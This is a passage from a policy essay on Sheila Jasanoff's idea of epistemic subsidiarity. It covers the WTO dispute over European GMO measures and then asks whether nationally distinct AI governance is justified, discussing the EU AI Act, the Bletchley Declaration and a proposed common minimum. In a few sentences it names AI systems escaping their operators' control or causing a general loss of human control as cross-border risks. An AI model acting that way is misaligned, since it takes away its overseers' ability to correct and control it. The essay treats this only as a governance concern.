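These limits fit poorly with the later comparison to voting rules. Nobody expects a country to give up its electoral system once political scientists agree on a better one. The 2005 proposal gives countries more freedom only while a risk is new and disputed, whereas the 2013 article argues for lasting protection of the way a country reasons. Temporary protection would be easier to write into a trade agreement, but it offers much less to anyone who wants permanently different national rules.

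The panel ruled against Europe on 29 September 2006. The official summary, which the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) reproduces, lists three main results:

| European measure | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| General moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | Undue delay; other claims rejected, including those about risk assessment and scientific evidence |
| Approval procedures for 27 products | Undue delay for 24; other claims rejected |
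| National bans | Not based on adequate risk assessments, so presumed to lack sufficient scientific evidence |

*Epistemic Jurisdictions*, a chapter on science and the courts, interprets the ruling as finding irregular procedure rather than insufficient science. That reading fits the ruling on the moratorium but not the one on the national bans. The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle, which permits action against serious harm before the science is certain, had become a general principle of international law. Its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), called the principle's legal status unsettled and said the panel could resolve the case without deciding the point.

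The brief therefore failed in its specific request about delay. Jasanoff writes that she and her colleagues had not expected to win, but wanted to see whether they could introduce new ideas into the WTO's thinking. The ruling took time to have any effect. According to the WTO (2008), Europe was still discussing the dispute with the three complainants in February 2008, and Argentina and Canada had given it more time to comply.

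The bans are the disputed measures closest to what epistemic subsidiarity would protect, since national governments were insisting on their own judgment. But those governments were also rejecting decisions that Europeans had made through shared institutions. A principle that protects both local and national preferences needs a way to choose between levels of government when they disagree, and the 2013 article does not provide one.

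### Objections

The premise that standards mix facts with political choices is well supported, but the proportions vary from one standard to another, as the smoking example shows. Where the evidence is strong and people agree on what to protect, a common assessment overrides little that is distinctively national.

The comparison with voting rules is more vulnerable, because a rule's age does not make it legitimate. Many democracies excluded women from voting for generations. Long-standing ways of using expertise can fail too. After the "mad cow" crisis, Britain dissolved its agriculture ministry and created the Food Standards Agency. Jasanoff can reply that epistemic subsidiarity restrains outsiders and leaves citizens free to reform their institutions. Jasanoff and Joly also defend pluralism without relying on tradition. They argue that different ways of thinking give everyone alternatives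 to the dominant solutions. That is a reason to value variety, but not to preserve any particular national practice.

A government may also use culture as an excuse, describing a policy as the national way of doing things when its citizens had no chance to object or when the policy violates their rights. Jasanoff's definition offers some defence, since it covers only "legitimate" preferences and concerns *public* reasoning, which a state can hardly claim if it silences its critics. But the article gives no test of legitimacy, and its main comparisons are between Western democracies. Constitutionalism could supply a test if the overarching norms included human rights, which would then limit how far national difference could go.

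Winickoff and colleagues come closer to offering a test when they answer the charge of protectionism. They admit that their approach could give governments more ways to disguise trade barriers as scientific regulation. They therefore reject complete deference and propose that panels check for discrimination and demand an open record of the evidence, public consultation and reasons behind a decision. They model this review on the "hard look" that American federal courts began to take at regulatory agencies in the 1970s.

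Such a record would expose a crude excuse. It would be less useful against a government with good lawyers, or where almost all producers of a product are foreign, since a ban can then treat everyone equally and still shelter domestic farmers. The American model also fits awkwardly with a theory of national difference, because a country that relies on the judgment of experienced individuals would find it harder to produce such a record than an American agency would. Jasanoff and her co-authors can rightly say that asking for reasons is less intrusive than dictating the answer, but asking for them still introduces some shared standard of good reasoning.

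National rules can also affect people elsewhere. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, the United States told the panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in modified crops. If so, protecting the way people reason in a large market may leave smaller countries less free to follow their own reasoning.

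The premise about harmonization applies most narrowly, because governments can agree on common rules without treating risk assessment as pure science. In January 2000 representatives of 129 countries adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which requires exporters to obtain an importing country's consent before shipping certain modified organisms. This common rule leaves room for national judgment, since the importing country can make a decision even without scientific certainty.

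The SPS Agreement is a treaty too, so the complainants could say they were holding Europe to a promise. Busch and colleagues answered that the agreement used terms such as "risk assessment" and "sufficient scientific evidence", and that a panel that gave those terms a single meaning could impose one country's way of reasoning on the others. That is a good reason to interpret such treaties cautiously, but it does not count against a treaty whose members have openly negotiated how they will assess a risk. An objector would have to show that such a treaty was unfair, for instance because powerful countries had dictated its terms.

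## What Jasanoff says about AI, and whether the argument applies to it

Well before the current debate about AI, Jasanoff was asking who should govern new technology. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), she rejects the beliefs that technology follows its own course and that only experts can manage it. She returned to the theme in 2022, when she received the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for scholarship in the humanities, social sciences, law and theology.

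In the prize lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World*, Jasanoff (2022) described epistemic subsidiarity as the freedom to make technological choices "consistent with a community's own values and forms of life". Her 2013 article defended a country's way of reasoning about a risk. The newer wording also covers the decision itself, so a country could refuse a technology it accepts as safe. Her example is the European Union's later policy of letting member states decide whether to grow genetically modified crops that the EU has authorized.

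The lecture also compares American and European rules for digital technology, though not for AI. As computers became better at storing personal data, European law, unlike American law, introduced new privacy rights, including a right to be forgotten. Jasanoff explains that Americans preferred information to flow freely, whatever the consequences, while Europeans feared that false or irrelevant memories would keep people from changing. On AI, she asks whether some of it should be built at all, and suggests that societies might do better to give up some machine intelligence and recover "more space for individual growth and autonomy".

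She wants the public to answer such questions, but the relevant public need not be a nation. It may be a neighbourhood resisting a development, or all of humanity in the case of climate change and heritable genome editing. She complained that no suitably varied cross-section of the world's population deliberated on technologies that could affect everyone, and that global institutions were inadequate for the task.

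### After ChatGPT

In a March 2023 keynote at the University of Chicago, Jasanoff asked what the "I" in AI stands for. People are intelligent in different ways, so someone with no sense of direction may have an excellent memory for faces. Money influences which kinds of intelligence developers favour, through what she called "political economies of intelligence". UChicago News' *How do we define human rights in the age of A.I.?* reports that she also asked whether the intelligence in AI is "individualist or communitarian", and recommended "deliberate slowness" in both technology and politics.

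That November she gave a keynote in Johannesburg on AI and sovereignty. According to the Holberg Prize's announcement, *Constitutions 2.0*, she planned to argue that the circulation of knowledge and technology was redefining global politics and called for "new forms of constitutional thinking at a transnational level". She also hoped to find other ideas of progress, especially in the Global South. A few weeks later, her program at Harvard, the STS Program, held a conference on AI. In *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), the organizers complained that arguments about innovation and global dominance had closed off debate in the United States, and they sought proposals for action at home and across borders.

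Jasanoff spoke about AI risk at more length in *Is AI friend or foe?*, a Harvard Gazette podcast from April 2024. After decades of studying risk, she was struck by how "inexplicit" the talk of AI threats was. People linked AI to extinction without saying whether they expected it to seize nuclear arsenals or displace human thinking, yet they described its benefits in detail. She complained, without dismissing the dangers, that societies invest in accelerators and neglect brakes, and that in America promises tend to drown out fears.

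In the same podcast she refused to separate ethics from regulation, because rules "express a population's collective values". That remark could support national differences in regulation, since populations hold different values. But her work on the internet suggests that a country's rules may express something other than its population's values. Jasanoff (2025), in *Sovereigns and subjects in the digital age*, recalls the early promise that the internet would set everyone free. The abstract in the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop* blames the failure of American regulation on legislators who would not restrain the country's main engine of growth. Arguments about privacy, misinformation and children's safety all failed to bring stricter control in Facebook's encounters with Congress.

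In 2022 Jasanoff presented weak American privacy rules as a preference of Americans. In the 2025 chapter she attributes weak digital regulation to legislators' unwillingness to restrain a profitable industry. Both explanations can be partly true, but the difference matters for AI because other countries have some reason to respect a people's preference and much less reason to respect a legislature's reluctance to regulate a rich industry.

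In November 2025, Jasanoff gave the Clarendon Law Lectures at Oxford. In one, she disputed the idea of "law lag", the belief that law cannot keep up with technology, which people use to justify letting innovators regulate themselves. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* (2025), she argued that the law has absorbed ideas of progress that help determine how far it defers to innovators. The Faculty's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026) reports that she questioned the assumption that invention serves the public good, in an interview that also covered AI.

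The transcripts, abstracts and news reports of these talks contain no comparison of national AI laws and no argument that they should differ. The case for nationally distinct AI governance and any application of Jasanoff's three models to AI are inferences from her work on chemicals, crops and trade.

### A charter for genome editing

Jasanoff has worked towards shared principles for genome editing, which could alter human beings themselves. In *Nature* in 2018, she and Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University proposed a global observatory. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes their plan for an international network of scholars and organizations that would collect scattered information, draw attention to neglected perspectives and promote exchange across cultures. Society's values and priorities, rather than scientists' research agendas, would drive its deliberations.

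The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which Jasanoff co-directs, held an international summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. According to the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025), more than 45 people spoke, and the discussions included perspectives from organized religion, disability groups and public health. The organizing committee then called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity.

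The committee's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* gives four principles for developing the charter: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and rethink the limits of research. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), the committee asked for a "new social compact" that would hold science and technology accountable for their part in shaping the meaning of human life.

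A charter on "emerging technologies" could plausibly cover AI. It would resemble Jasanoff's model of constitutionalism and face the same difficulty over what the shared norms mean. For example, Germany forbids creating embryos for research and Britain licenses it, yet each could defend its law as compatible with human dignity. The drafters would have to choose between these positions or leave the term open enough to allow both.

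Even so, the call for a charter makes it hard to cite Jasanoff as an opponent of common norms. She objects to scientists and companies setting the direction and the public discussing the consequences afterward.

### Harms that cross borders

Separate regimes for AI can coexist when a system's effects stay where people use it. If one country's courts use software to assess defendants and its neighbour's courts do not, neither choice interferes with the other. Much the same is true of AI in schools and welfare offices.

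The EU's AI Act already lets different national rules coexist to some extent. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people. Each member state decides whether to allow those exceptions, and may pass stricter laws.

A model's capabilities are harder to contain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, people in other countries can copy them. A criminal can also use a model in one country to attack computers in another. Nuclear power, which Jasanoff discusses in the Holberg lecture, presents the same problem. She cites Austria's ban on it to show that societies can choose their own technological path, but fallout from the 1986 explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl still reached Austria.

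An AI catastrophe could harm a country with strict laws as much as one with none, for example if a system helped someone make a pandemic pathogen or escaped its operators' control. Citizens of the strict country would bear a risk they had no part in accepting. National self-government is then an argument *for* common rules, because a people cannot decide how much risk to run if the most permissive country's laws determine it.

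Jasanoff's complaint about vague threats is a fair challenge to this argument, but advocates of common rules can partly answer it. Some pathways to disaster are specific enough to test, and leading developers check whether new models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A general loss of human control is harder to specify. But anyone who defends Europe's right to restrict genetically modified crops before the science was settled cannot easily demand certainty before governments restrict AI.

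Competition also weakens national limits. A government may fear that restraining its own companies will drive investment abroad, and companies can use that fear when they lobby. Congress's treatment of Facebook suggests that legislators can be reluctant to restrain a successful industry. With a common rule, they could no longer use the excuse that foreign rivals will ignore any limit, though they would still be reluctant.

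*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026), a comparison of the United States, China and the EU, concludes that their differing narratives produce conflicting policies and leave international governance too weak for the problems AI presents. An advocate of common rules can therefore accept Jasanoff's account of how countries differ and still regard the differences as something to overcome.

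### Whose reasons

Under cosmopolitanism, governments would try to understand and respect one another's reasons. With AI, many of those reasons would be companies' reasons, because a few firms in the United States and China build the leading systems, run many of the safety tests and decide which results to publish. A regulator in Kenya or Norway who accepts one of these systems relies partly on a foreign company's judgment. The company may have assumed languages, habits or legal remedies that the regulator's country lacks, just as the chemical standards at Bhopal depended on conditions that did not hold in India.

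Jasanoff offers questions that could make such judgments easier to examine. In a 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, she suggests asking who posed the questions for the experts, who claims expert knowledge, on what authority, with what evidence, under what oversight, how opposing views can be raised, and how disagreements are settled. If governments published the answers for each powerful model they allowed, other governments could assess the reasoning without having to accept the conclusion.

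In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their AI systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on what the systems can do and where they fall short. Such reports can help foreign regulators, but the commitments give neither American citizens nor foreigners a new statutory right to see the evidence or challenge it in court.

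The commitments also don't fit well with Jasanoff's account of the United States, where open files and lawsuits help to make technical decisions credible. They are more like the 1986 framework for biotechnology, which also avoided new legislation. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, describe American federal policy on AI as piecemeal and voluntary, in contrast with the EU's comprehensive law. This shows a national difference, but there is only a weak case for protecting an arrangement between a president and a few companies as a nation's *public* reasoning.

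The influence of these companies is also a reason to distrust common rules. The countries and firms with the most technical staff would probably write much of any global standard, and other countries would have to follow it. Researchers also disagree about how to establish that an advanced model is safe, so both certainty and consensus about AI safety are low. Jasanoff and her colleagues wanted trade panels to allow a wide range of national measures in that situation.

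Values differ even where the evidence is good. A test can measure how often a facial recognition system identifies the wrong person, but not how much privacy people should give up for a safer street. Separate rules also let governments learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a bad global rule would affect every country.

These arguments are strongest when a country suffers most of the harm from its own errors and can correct them. If one country's error could do irreversible harm to others, scientific uncertainty becomes a reason to agree on a limit. Smaller countries also don't escape powerful ones by refusing common rules. Without such rules, they may have to choose between the systems American and Chinese companies offer and no advanced AI at all.

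### A common minimum

In July 2026 the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that a new scientific panel "will give us the evidence" and that the dialogue must give the world direction, according to the United Nations. This is close to the sequence Jasanoff criticizes in the American Red Book, facts first and politics afterwards. Before the panel can gather evidence, someone has to decide which dangers it should study, and governments will disagree about that.

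According to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*, Guterres also argued that AI is advancing faster than governance can adapt. That sounds like the "law lag" that Jasanoff disputes, but he used the claim to urge governments to act, whereas she objects to people using it to excuse innovators from regulation.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has gone further with a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties accept common principles, but each chooses whether to apply them directly to private companies or to deal with companies in other ways. This is constitutionalism in practice, and it leaves room both for national styles and for governments that would rather do little. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* argues that the EU's work on the convention also extends the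 reach of the EU's own rights-based approach.

An earlier and looser agreement includes both the United States and China. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI safety. They agreed to identify the risks they share and accepted that national approaches to those risks may differ. They also called for safety testing and more transparency from developers, both of which could form part of a common minimum. The declaration's goal of "human-centric" AI is less suitable, because countries want AI for different purposes, and a French citizen may see a threat in something the Chinese government thinks serves people.

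A common minimum would cover the ways one country's choices endanger others. It could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect model weights from theft, report serious incidents promptly and keep a reliable way to shut a system down. Each country could add stricter rules and decide for itself about facial recognition, AI tutors or automated welfare decisions. The EU's policy on genetically modified crops is a precedent for this division.

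National ways of reasoning would still affect the minimum. Countries could agree that developers must test a model but disagree about what counts as passing. On Jasanoff's account of expert advice, American officials might look for a measured threshold, British officials for the judgment of trusted experts, and German officials for agreement in a representative committee. Regulators can use their own method for risks that stay within their country. But when a risk crosses borders, the least demanding method determines how safe everyone is, so the minimum would have to prescribe part of the method too. That would override some national reasoning, but the modest version of epistemic subsidiarity allows this on good grounds, and danger to other countries is such a ground.

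*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* recommends starting with narrow technical domains in which countries have the same practical needs. Incident reports are a promising candidate, since a government can learn from a foreign accident whatever its vision of AI. But countries would have to agree on what counts as an incident. One government might consider a system that helps police identify protesters a serious failure, while another considers it a success. Countries could begin with events they all consider failures, such as the theft of a powerful model.

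Governments might also treat a minimum as a maximum if they feared losing business by exceeding it. The EU is better placed than most to resist that pressure, because few large companies want to give up its market and the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there. Smaller countries would have less bargaining power, so for them the content of the minimum matters more than the freedom to exceed it.

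The 27 countries under the AI Act share detailed rules, including extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but they already had a common parliament and court. The United States and China share neither, so an agreement between them would need its own means of detecting violations, such as inspections of the data centres where companies train their models.
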